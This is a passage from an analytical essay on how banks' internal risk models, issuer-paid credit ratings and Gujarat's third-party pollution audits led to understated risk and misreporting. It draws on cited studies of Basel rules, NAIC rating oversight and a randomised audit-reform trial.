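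That comparison is weaker than it looks because the yellow group contained only 24 observations, and a bank with seven recent exceptions may well have a worse model than a bank with two. Exceptions also cluster because turbulent markets tend to stay turbulent, and the simple averages don't adjust for this. The other tests are more persuasive. Low equity had a stronger effect at banks with large trading businesses, which had more to gain from under-reporting. It also had a stronger effect after a bank's share price had fallen, when new capital was expensive, though the fall could also reflect unexpected losses at the bank.

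Most banks had modest amounts at stake in trading. The capital requirement for trading averaged 4.1% of the sample banks' core capital in 2008, so a 20% understatement would have saved a typical bank about 1% of that capital. Most banks have far more at stake in their loans.

### Different estimates for the same borrower

For a loan, the most important estimate is the probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to meet its obligations within a year. Under Basel II, a lower probability meant a lower capital requirement. After Germany adopted the standard in 2007, 45 of its banks used their own models. They switched one loan portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, therefore, a bank's own estimates determined the capital requirement for some of its loans but not for others.

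Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared default estimates for companies that had borrowed from two banks, only one of which had switched the relevant portfolio to using its own estimates to set capital. A company that defaults on one loan is generally counted as being in default on all of them, so the two banks were predicting the same event and their estimates should have been similar. The estimates used to set capital were 22–29% lower, which reduced the capital requirement for a typical loan by 12.5–17.5%.

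Loans in the switched portfolios also defaulted more often than the banks had predicted in every year from 2008 to 2012. Behn and colleagues put the difference at 0.5 to 1 percentage point in an earlier version of the study. For loans in the other portfolios, the same banks' predictions were about right or slightly too high. The banks charged higher interest on the switched loans, 8.8% on average against 7.9%, which suggests they knew these loans were not safer.

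The table divides the switched loans into four equal groups by the probability the bank reported. The last two columns show the capital required for €100 of unsecured lending.

| Reported probability of default | Actual default rate divided by reported probability | Capital from the reported figure | Capital from the actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
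| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Under the Basel formula, a small cut in the estimated default rate saves the most capital when the estimate is already low, and the lowest estimates were the furthest below the actual default rates. Some of this pattern would appear even if the banks were honest, because random errors would make many of the lowest estimates too low and many of the highest too high. But random errors can't explain why defaults exceeded the estimates in all four groups. Behn and colleagues calculate that using the actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

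Researchers found similar behaviour in the United States, where federal agencies collect each bank's estimates for large loans shared by several banks. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, examined estimates from 15 banks between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital tended to report a lower probability of default than other banks did for the same loan. Across a portfolio, the gap between a weak bank's estimates and a strong bank's could reach one percentage point, enough to change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third.

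Optimism about borrowers does not seem to explain why weak banks reported lower risk. The link between low capital and low risk estimates remained when Plosser and Santos allowed for each bank's usual attitude to risk, and it was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know least. The weak banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates they charged, so these banks seem to have used information in pricing that they left out of their reports. However, some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine how much capital they had to hold.

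Most of the disagreement between banks' risk estimates does not come from some banks consistently estimating lower risk than others. Berg and Koziol (2017), in *An analysis of the consistency of banks' internal ratings*, compared 40 German banks' estimates for 17,000 borrowers and found that consistent differences between banks explained only 5% of the variation. Using the average of all the banks' risk weights would have changed the capital ratio of each of the ten largest banks by at most a tenth, or about one percentage point. This method can't reveal an understatement that all the banks share, but the comparison with actual defaults did reveal one.

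### Lowering the number within the rules

The German banks' estimates for existing loans hardly changed when a portfolio switched to the new method. But when researchers checked in 2009 and 2010, the banks had underestimated defaults by 0.8 to 1 percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that staff may have stopped feeding unfavourable judgements, such as doubts about a company's managers, into the models. If so, a supervisor could have approved a good model and later received less accurate estimates from it.

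Banks understated risk more where they were allowed to estimate more of the inputs themselves. They understated it less for the very few borrowers with an outside credit rating, which supervisors could compare with the bank's own estimate.

In trading, a bank can lower its value at risk through its choice of historical data. A common method applies each past day's market movements to the bank's current portfolio and finds the loss that the portfolio would have exceeded on 1% of those days. If the ten worst days in recent years happened about 600 trading days ago, a bank that uses 500 days of data leaves them all out, while a bank that uses 750 days includes them. One of those ten days then determines the second bank's value at risk, because 1% of 750 days is 7.5.

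A bank can also choose how to estimate its loss over a ten-day holding period. It can estimate the ten-day loss directly, or estimate a one-day loss and multiply it by the square root of ten, about 3.2. The shortcut works if each day's result is independent of the last, but it underestimates the loss if losses tend to continue from day to day, as they can in a panic.

Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026), in *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, found that reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of historical data. Banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Banks that used a less conservative simulation method reported less risk than others but actually had more. A supervisor could expose such choices by requiring every bank to also report its risk using one prescribed method and data window.

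### The case for internal models

Under Basel I, the 1988 standard, banks needed the same capital for a loan to a stable company as for one to a struggling company. They could therefore earn more without adding capital by lending to riskier borrowers. Internal models were meant to remove that incentive and draw on banks' knowledge of their customers. They also encouraged better risk management, since German supervisors approved a model only if the bank could show it had used the model in its own business for at least three years.

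The approved German models predicted too few defaults overall, but they were better than those awaiting approval at distinguishing companies that would default from those that would not. Like the risk assessments of chemical plants, they ranked risks better than they measured them. The German banks that adopted the models also increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, especially to companies they rated as safe. The reform was meant to have this effect, but the banks' estimates for those companies were the least accurate. Behn and colleagues did not try to calculate whether the reform's benefits outweighed its costs.

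In theory, closer supervision can leave the regulator worse off. In *Regulating a Model*, Leitner and Yilmaz (2017) give an example of a bank that needs permission for a $1 project, which returns $2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The project's value depends on which of four equally likely situations the bank is in. On average, it would lose 80 cents in the first, lose 20 cents in each of the second and third, and gain 60 cents in the fourth. The regulator wants the project to go ahead only in the fourth. The bank's shareholders also want it in the second, because the bank's lenders would bear much of the loss.

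The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the exact situation, a crude one that only rules out the first, or both. If the regulator will see any model the bank builds, the bank builds only the crude one. The regulator then permits the project in the other three situations, where its average value is positive, and the bank invests in all three. If the regulator agrees not to look at the detailed model, the bank builds both and uses the detailed one to avoid investing in the third situation, in which its shareholders would lose too. Averaged over the four situations, society's gain rises from 5 cents to 10.

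This result depends on how much the bank gains from knowing more. If the bank in the example had less debt, it would build the detailed model even with the regulator watching, and the expected gain would be 15 cents. Leitner and Yilmaz find that full monitoring is best when the bank's gain from information is either very large or very small. Their argument is a reason for regulators to be cautious about demanding every internal analysis, but it is a much weaker objection to backtesting, because a bank can't avoid a count of its losses by knowing less about its risks.

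### Floors and limits

Since the financial crisis, the Basel Committee has kept internal models but reduced how far they can lower a bank's capital requirement. Its main tool is the output floor, which it agreed in 2017. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement is based, with both its own models and the committee's standard weights. It must then use the modelled total or 72.5% of the standard total, whichever is higher. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At a basic requirement of 8%, that raises its required capital from €4 billion to €5.8 billion. But the floor doesn't stop a bank whose models give €90 billion from adjusting them to give €75 billion, since both are above the floor.

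The leverage ratio ignores risk. It requires core capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, so a bank can't reduce this requirement by changing a risk estimate. Used alone, it would recreate the problem of Basel I, because a risky loan would need no more capital than a government bond. It works better as a backstop to the risk-based requirement.

The committee also stopped banks from modelling some risks, including the loss on a defaulted loan to a large company. It raised the minimum probability of default that banks may use for a company to 0.05%. That minimum would have made little difference in Germany, where the safest quarter of modelled loans had an average reported probability of 0.06% and an actual default rate of 0.53%.

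For trading, the new standard bases capital on the average loss on the worst days instead of on value at risk, but it still counts exceptions. The multipliers published by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, now run from 1.5 to 2 instead of from 3 to 4. Sizova criticises the standard for halving the penalties, but the top multiplier is still a third higher than the bottom one, so the penalty is proportionally the same. A large understatement of risk can still lower required capital by more than the penalty raises it. More usefully, a trading desk now loses permission to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year. A desk that reported a value at risk of 70 when the true figure was 100 would be slightly more likely than not to exceed that limit.

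Countries have adopted these reforms at different speeds. The European Union has applied the output floor since January 2025, at a level that is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. It has postponed the new trading rules until 2027. Britain's version is due to start in January 2027, with new rules for trading models a year later and the full floor from 2030.

Large American banks already face a stricter floor for loans. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, regulators make them calculate their capital ratios with both their own models and standard weights, and hold them to the lower ratio. A bank whose ratio is lower under the standard weights gains nothing by understating the risk of its loans. But both calculations use the bank's trading models, so it can still gain by understating its trading risk. In 2023 regulators proposed to end the largest banks' use of their own credit models in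 these calculations, as part of a package that would have raised capital requirements. After the banks strongly opposed the package, regulators began rewriting it. In November 2025 they loosened the leverage requirement for the largest banks, which makes the risk-based requirement, and therefore the trading models, more important.

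## Assessors paid by the firm they assess: credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an outside opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Before 2008, the company or bank that issued a bond chose the agency that rated it and paid the fee. This weakened the independence that should protect an outside rating from the temptation a bank faces when it models its own loans. Regulators also relied on ratings in their rules on capital and permitted investments. A bank or insurer could hold a bond rated AAA, the highest grade, with very little capital. Issuers were therefore paying for a grade that investors needed to meet regulatory requirements, whether or not anyone believed it was accurate.

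### How issuers came to pay

The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors in printed manuals. They had done a poor job of anticipating the collapse of bond prices after 1929, and their business stagnated for decades, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. Photocopiers probably contributed to the change, since one subscriber could copy a manual for many others. The Penn Central railway's default in 1970 probably contributed too, because it made investors nervous and issuers more willing to pay for reassurance.

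The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, first gave rating agencies official recognition in 1975, when it let brokers hold less capital against bonds that a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" had rated highly. It gave this status to Moody's, S&P and Fitch, published no clear criteria for granting it, and admitted few other agencies over the next three decades. Other regulators used the SEC's list in their own rules.

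American insurance regulators could assess insurers' bonds themselves instead of relying on credit ratings, through an office of their association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2003 the NAIC gave up most of this work by exempting rated bonds, and a trade body for insurers praised the "regulatory streamlining", as Insurance Journal (2003) reported. Since then, most rated bonds have automatically received the regulatory grade that matches their rating.

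### How a pool of mortgages became mostly AAA

To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank collects thousands of home loans and sells claims on the borrowers' payments in slices called tranches. The bottom tranche absorbs losses first, and the top one loses money only after all the others are gone. A rating agency estimates how many borrowers will default, how much of each loan the lender will recover and to what extent borrowers will default at the same time. These estimates determine how much of the pool can be rated AAA. Moody's compared each tranche's expected loss with a table of "idealized" loss rates, which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* reproduces.

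Defaults are correlated when they tend to happen together. Suppose a pool contains two loans of $100, each with a 10% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing, and the bank divides the pool into two tranches of $100. The top tranche loses money only if both borrowers default. The chance of that is 1% if their defaults are unrelated, but close to 10% if both borrowers work at the same factory and would lose their jobs together.

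The next example uses invented numbers and the formula behind the Basel capital requirements for loans. In a very large pool, each loan has a 10% chance of default, and a default costs half the loan. The pool's average loss is therefore 5%, however correlated the defaults are. The AAA tranche may have no more than a one-in-1,000 chance of losing anything.

| Assumed correlation | Pool loss that the AAA tranche must survive | Share of the pool rated AAA |
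|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 86% |
| 10% | 19% | 81% |
| 20% | 27% | 73% |
| 30% | 34% | 66% |

Investors accept less interest on a AAA tranche, so a bank profits from making that tranche larger and wants the agency to assume a low correlation. If the agency assumes a correlation of 5% and the true correlation is 20%, the AAA tranche has about a one in 20 chance of losing money.

Banks also pooled the lower tranches of many mortgage securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), divided the CDOs into tranches and obtained AAA ratings for most of each CDO. Correlation mattered even more for CDOs, because a national fall in house prices could wipe out nearly all of the pooled tranches at once.

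Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. Actual losses were smaller than the downgrades suggest. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated that privately issued AAA home-loan securities from before the crash had lost 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. Many investors could bear that loss, but it was hundreds of times what Moody's allowed in its table for an AAA security over ten years.

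### Payment, shopping or honest error?

The agencies may have been too generous because issuers paid them, because issuers could choose among them, or because they honestly misjudged house prices. These causes need different remedies, since changing who pays an agency would not correct an honest error in its forecast.

S&P's switch to charging issuers in 1974 allows an unusually clean test of whether who pays affects ratings, because Moody's was already charging issuers and rated many of the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and no different afterwards. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved a typical issuer about 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a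 year.

S&P may have been too strict before issuers began to pay, in which case its higher ratings could have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) makes this argument, with evidence that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after the change. An issuer that hires an agency can also give it private information. But better information should have raised some ratings and lowered others across all kinds of bonds, and Jiang and colleagues found increases only where S&P could expect higher fees or where the issuer's credit was weaker. Issuer payment could have both improved the agencies' information and biased their ratings, though the bias was small. It probably grew in the mortgage business, where a few large banks brought the agencies much of their work and could take it elsewhere.

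Letting issuers choose among agencies can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of one notch (one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A+). An issuer that sees all three opinions and publishes only the highest, a practice called rating shopping, will get a rating that averages about 0.85 notches too high. Mortgage tranches rated only by S&P had more downgrades than those rated only by Moody's or Fitch, which is consistent with rating shopping. But most tranches had two or three ratings, which left less room for it.

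Pure shopping also predicts that securities with two ratings should be safer than those with one. But in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Tang found that AAA CDO tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than those rated by only one of them. The agencies often disagreed widely about correlation and even asset quality, yet they usually arrived at AAA tranches of identical size. Independent calculations with such different assumptions would rarely produce the same result. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang concluded that each agency was adjusting its ratings to match its competitor's, a practice they call catering.

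The strongest evidence of such adjustments comes from comparing one agency's ratings with its own model. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and found that the AAA tranches the agency approved were on average 12.1% larger than those its model implied. Assuming a correlation of 10% instead of 20% has a similar effect in the table above. The agency tended to add more where the model allowed only a small AAA tranche, and the CDOs with the largest additions later suffered the most severe downgrades. Griffin and Tang also found the model's output more accurate than the final ratings, although an analyst may have good reasons to overrule a model.

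Honest error was also important. American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide in the decades the agencies' data covered, so their models gave little weight to the possibility. Banks that created CDOs kept many of the top tranches, and Citigroup and Merrill Lynch each lost tens of billions of dollars on them. The banks would hardly have kept these tranches if they had known the ratings were wrong.

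The error about house prices best explains why so many mortgage securities failed together, since inflated ratings could not plausibly have caused losses on that scale in a rising market. But it can't explain why an agency's ratings differed from its own model's results, because the model would already include any mistake about house prices. Commercial pressure further enlarged top-rated tranches that this mistake had already made too large.

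The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that having issuers pay for ratings produces a less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But the ratings, like the German banks' models, were better at ranking risks than at estimating their size, which is what capital rules depend on.

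### Why an official role can make ratings less informative

In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, Partnoy (1999) argued that agencies were selling "regulatory licenses". Once a rule rewards investors for holding highly rated bonds, an agency can sell its ratings even if they contain no new information. Investors also have less reason to do their own research, because a bond they consider risky requires no more capital than a safe one with the same rating. Some will prefer the risky one for its higher interest. Until 2021, American life insurers needed the same capital for every bond from AAA down to A−, and they tended to buy the riskier bonds among those with the same capital requirement.

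This argument explains why bad ratings can keep selling, but it explains less well why they are too high. S&P's ratings rose in 1974, a year before the SEC's rule, although bank regulators had used ratings since the 1930s. Payment by issuers can evidently bias ratings without much support from regulation. Regulatory reliance makes the bias more dangerous because it gives buyers a reason to welcome inflated ratings.

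### Reforms after 2008

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules. Bank regulators replaced them with formulas and other measures of credit risk. The act did not bind state insurance regulators, who kept using ratings. Partnoy (2017) argued in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* that the reforms as a whole had failed, partly because regulators had resisted them.

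Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker wanted to stop issuers from choosing the agencies that rated their mortgage-backed and similar securities. Under their amendment, which the Senate passed, a board would have assigned an agency to each new security, much as researchers assigned auditors to factories in an experiment in India. Issuers would still have paid, but an agency could no longer have won business by giving generous ratings. The final act required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published a study in 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but it never created the board.

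The US Justice Department and several states sued or investigated the agencies over their pre-crisis ratings. S&P settled for $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's for about $864 million in 2017. The settlements came about a decade after the ratings, when many of the people who had assigned them had left those jobs.

The European Union lets investors and issuers claim damages from an agency that breaks its rules intentionally or through gross negligence, if the breach affected a rating. A 2013 law also requires issuers of securities made from other securitised debt, such as mortgage CDOs, to change agencies every four years. Rotation limits how long an agency can profit from pleasing one client, but the next agency still has to win the issuer's business. By 2013, few issuers were still selling the type of security the rule covers.

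### Regulators hire their own modellers

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) made the most direct attempt to replace issuer-paid ratings. In 2009 it hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate losses on insurers' home-loan securities, and it later hired BlackRock to do the same for those backed by commercial property. Issuers did not pay either firm for this work, though both firms traded such securities for their own clients.

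The reform changed what the assessment measured as well as who produced it. The capital requirement now depended on the expected loss relative to the bond's value in the insurer's accounts. Suppose an insurer had written a $100 bond down to $60 and the modeller expected investors to recover $65. The expected loss was zero, so the bond received the best grade, even if a worse housing market could easily have cut the recovery to $50, causing the kind of unexpected loss that capital exists to cover.

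The economists Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi later found that insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets, especially if they were short of capital. Insurers also bought a larger share of new, riskier mortgage securities. The NAIC had weakened the requirement at the same time as it found a more independent assessor, so the episode is weak evidence on whether independent assessment works.

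Recent results remain favourable to insurers. AAM, an asset manager for insurers, reports in *NAIC's Updated Grid and Bond Designations* (2026) that about 72% of BBB-rated bonds kept a grade indicating no expected loss. The agencies may have rated these bonds too strictly, or the modeller's scenarios may be too mild, and only a serious housing downturn would show which is true.

In 2023 the NAIC adopted a plan to extend its own modelling to collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which divide pools of company loans into tranches, but it repeatedly postponed the change. After a study by the American Academy of Actuaries, it proposed in August 2026 to return to agency ratings, according to the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026). It did adopt new capital requirements for CLOs. These include an additional charge of 11.77 percentage points for certain tranches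 rated BBB− or lower that make up 4% of the pool or less, according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026). A thin tranche warrants extra capital because losses slightly above the estimate can wipe it out.

### Private ratings of insurers' loans

The current dispute concerns private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to the party that pays for them and a few others. American life insurers held $478 billion of bonds with such ratings in 2025, about ten times as much as in the late 2010s, according to *Market Knows Best*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper (Drexler and Polacek, 2026). Three smaller agencies, KBRA, Morningstar DBRS and Egan-Jones, issue most of these ratings.

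Investors often pay for private ratings themselves, and reformers once proposed having investors pay as the cure for bias. But an insurer needs less capital when its investments are rated higher, so it wants high ratings just as an issuer does. In 2021 the NAIC replaced its six capital grades with 20, which raised capital requirements more for some insurers than for others. Drexler and Polacek found that the insurers facing larger increases turned to private ratings more than the rest did. If insurers used these ratings only to keep business information confidential, the two groups should have behaved alike.

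The NAIC had itself found large discrepancies. It compared its staff's grades for 109 securities with the private ratings those securities later received, according to The Royal Gazette. The private ratings were on average 3.01 notches higher at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones, and 17 securities moved up to investment grade (BBB− or better), as The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports. An insurer would seldom pay for a second opinion it expected to be lower, so the comparison shows what insurers could gain by shopping for ratings, but not how inflated private ratings are in general. In May 2025 the NAIC (2025) withdrew its report of these findings for "further editorial work", saying that readers could misconstrue it.

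Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School found that insurers were about twice as likely to write down a privately rated bond within a year as a publicly rated one with the same grade, according to investment writer Larry Swedroe's summary in *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks*. The difference disappeared for the few privately rated bonds that also had a public rating, which suggests that agencies are more careful when the market can see their work. The study estimated that lowering every private rating by two notches would have required an extra $4.5 billion of capital a year on average.

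Within days, three executives at KBRA, which earns fees from private ratings, objected that a write-down is an accounting decision and does not prove that a rating was wrong (Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt, 2026). They added that the strongest results came from bonds below investment grade, about a tenth of the privately rated total, so a two-notch cut for all privately rated bonds was unjustified. Even if the estimate were right, the missing capital would equal only about 0.5% of the industry's total.

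Drexler and Polacek's paper, published three months later, addresses part of this. It uses defaults instead of write-downs and still finds that private ratings are too high, by about one notch overall and three among investment-grade bonds. So the problem does not seem to be confined to the riskiest bonds, although the two studies differ on where it is worst. The paper also supports the industry on one point. Privately rated bonds pay about 1.26 percentage points more interest than comparable publicly rated ones, but part of this compensates investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell. Treating all of it as hidden default risk would exaggerate the ratings inflation.

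KBRA is probably right that the total is small for the industry, but insurers owned by private-equity firms hold considerably more privately rated debt than others. When S&P rates an insurer, it makes its own assessment of any bonds whose ratings from other agencies it doubts, one of its analysts told Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025).

The NAIC can now do something similar. Its power to override a rating it considers unreasonable became operational in 2026, but regulators expect "very limited use" of it, according to an NAIC briefing. The number of private ratings its staff must review has grown more than tenfold since 2018, while the number of analysts has barely changed. The NAIC is also developing a procedure for testing the agencies whose ratings it accepts. Under a draft from October 2026, it would compare their ratings with historical data and examine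 individual securities, according to Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026). It hoped to adopt the procedure by the end of 2026.

Insurers complain that the NAIC has not specified which results would trigger action against an agency, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan*. One simple test would be to publish how often bonds defaulted at each grade for each agency. KBRA's executives criticised the Columbia study because its data did not identify the agency behind each rating. The NAIC already collects the report that explains each private rating, so it could supply that information.

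## Experiments that changed who chooses and pays the auditor

The United States never tried the Senate's plan to have a board assign rating agencies to securities, but economists have tested a similar arrangement for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They knew of no earlier reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed what outside auditors gain by reporting honestly.

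Gujarat's High Court had ordered the audits in 1996, after farmers sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. Each year, a highly polluting plant had to hire a certified auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the board. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, by far the most common kind. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

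The board distrusted the reports and made little use of them. Manufacturers then argued that the audits were useless and asked the court to end them. The court refused in 2010 and told the board to act on the reports, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system, which applied to the 2009 and 2010 audits, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

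- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund that the researchers had raised, so the plant no longer paid.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
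- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not know that anyone might check their work.

### Readings just under the limit

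Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a boiler's chimney. When the colleges re-measured, 59% of the readings were over the limit. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

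The auditors' readings could have clustered just below the limit without anyone inventing numbers, if plants were cleaning their exhaust just enough to comply or the government had set the limit at a level that most plants already met. In either case the colleges' readings would have clustered too, but they did not. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, presumably because auditors who had not measured anything found it easiest to write down a figure slightly below the limit.

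A similar pattern appears in car inspections. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that the number of emissions results drops abruptly at the legal threshold. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Regulators can look for similar drops in reports they already hold to decide, at little cost, where to re-measure.

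Across all the air and water pollutants in the Gujarat trial, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly one reading in 20. Some of the apparently false readings may have been honest, because plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the colleges were, and may have run their filters only for the auditor. This cannot explain most of the false readings, because plants under the new system also knew the audit dates, and the gap between the auditors' and the colleges' readings there was small.

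Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so the improvement did not come mainly from more honest firms joining the trial.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the other plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, gives a combined 28% fall for air and water, which doesn't show this difference.

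The size of the fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank by nearly half, though they had good reason to think those readings were real. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where they found it under one and a half times the limit.

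### Which change did the work?

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test them separately, and they argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could still bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings. If plants could choose their auditors, auditors could still win work by being known as lenient, even with repeat readings. And an auditor whose fee does not cover the cost of measuring cannot afford to measure properly, however the fee is paid.

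The bonus started a year later than the other changes, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, with no similar jump at the other plants. But the researchers had also just shown auditors how accurate they had been in the first year and reassigned them to plants, and either step could have contributed to the jump. Repeat readings may also have improved accuracy on their own. At the end of the trial, audit firms that the colleges had recently checked reported more accurately at plants under the old system too, although the researchers call this evidence tentative.

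Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Another study they cite found that two credit rating agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors, differed more in their ratings of the same companies when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Reputation offers a weaker incentive to be accurate. There was some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more in Gujarat's old market, but most plants had little reason to pay extra for accuracy.

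The researchers put the new system's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that auditors and the colleges might have begun colluding if the system had lasted longer than two years. The old audits were so bad that almost any serious checking would have improved them, so an industry whose auditors already take their measurements would have less to gain.

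### What Gujarat kept

The board approved the reforms in 2012 and introduced them in 2015, after the High Court agreed. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL announced that the new guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that helped pay for the trial, reports that the board had still not begun repeat readings at the plants. Board officials instead read through the audit reports, a check that would not reveal an invented number just below the limit.

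Gujarat therefore adopted a combination of measures that the experiment had not tested, and it left out the checks on whether auditors reported truthfully. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up only the practicable suggestions and kept the rest for later. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but had not adopted them by 2019.

India's national government has since adopted part of this approach. Its Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 provide for auditors to be assigned at random, according to *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis by two law students published by Law and Other Things. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. The students object that this makes the private audit only advisory. The rule could also serve as a check on auditors, but only if officials take their own measurements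 often enough to disagree. The National Productivity Council, a government-backed body, will certify auditors and monitor their performance, Hindustan Times reported in March 2026.

### More inspections

Regulators could instead inspect plants more often themselves. The same economists tested this in Gujarat alongside the audit trial. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that they doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and had the board choose the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly. According to an earlier version of the paper, the board issued more than twice as many citations to these plants but found no additional extreme polluters.

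When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the suspected worst ones up to ten times. The researchers modelled its behaviour using the experimental data. In the model, inspections that the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This does not contradict the audit trial, where random assignment helped by preventing plants from choosing lenient auditors. Random inspections were less effective because they sent officials to plants that were too clean to face a serious penalty. Even so, Duflo and colleagues found that the board knew little about how much each plant polluted, so better measurements would have helped it choose.

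Norway's environmental regulator ran a small randomised experiment on firms that audit themselves. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2013) found that on-site audits detected more violations than self-audits. Telle interprets the difference as under-reporting, though trained inspectors may also notice problems that a plant's own staff miss. Telling firms that audits would become more frequent had no effect on their compliance, but an actual audit improved it substantially. If auditors respond in the same way, Gujarat's promise to double-check their work will have little effect until someone visits the plants to do so.

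### Inspectors who compete for customers

Car owners in many places can choose which private garage tests their exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The study was observational, and areas with many garages might differ in other ways, such as having newer cars. Still, the loss of failed customers gives garages a reason to be lenient.

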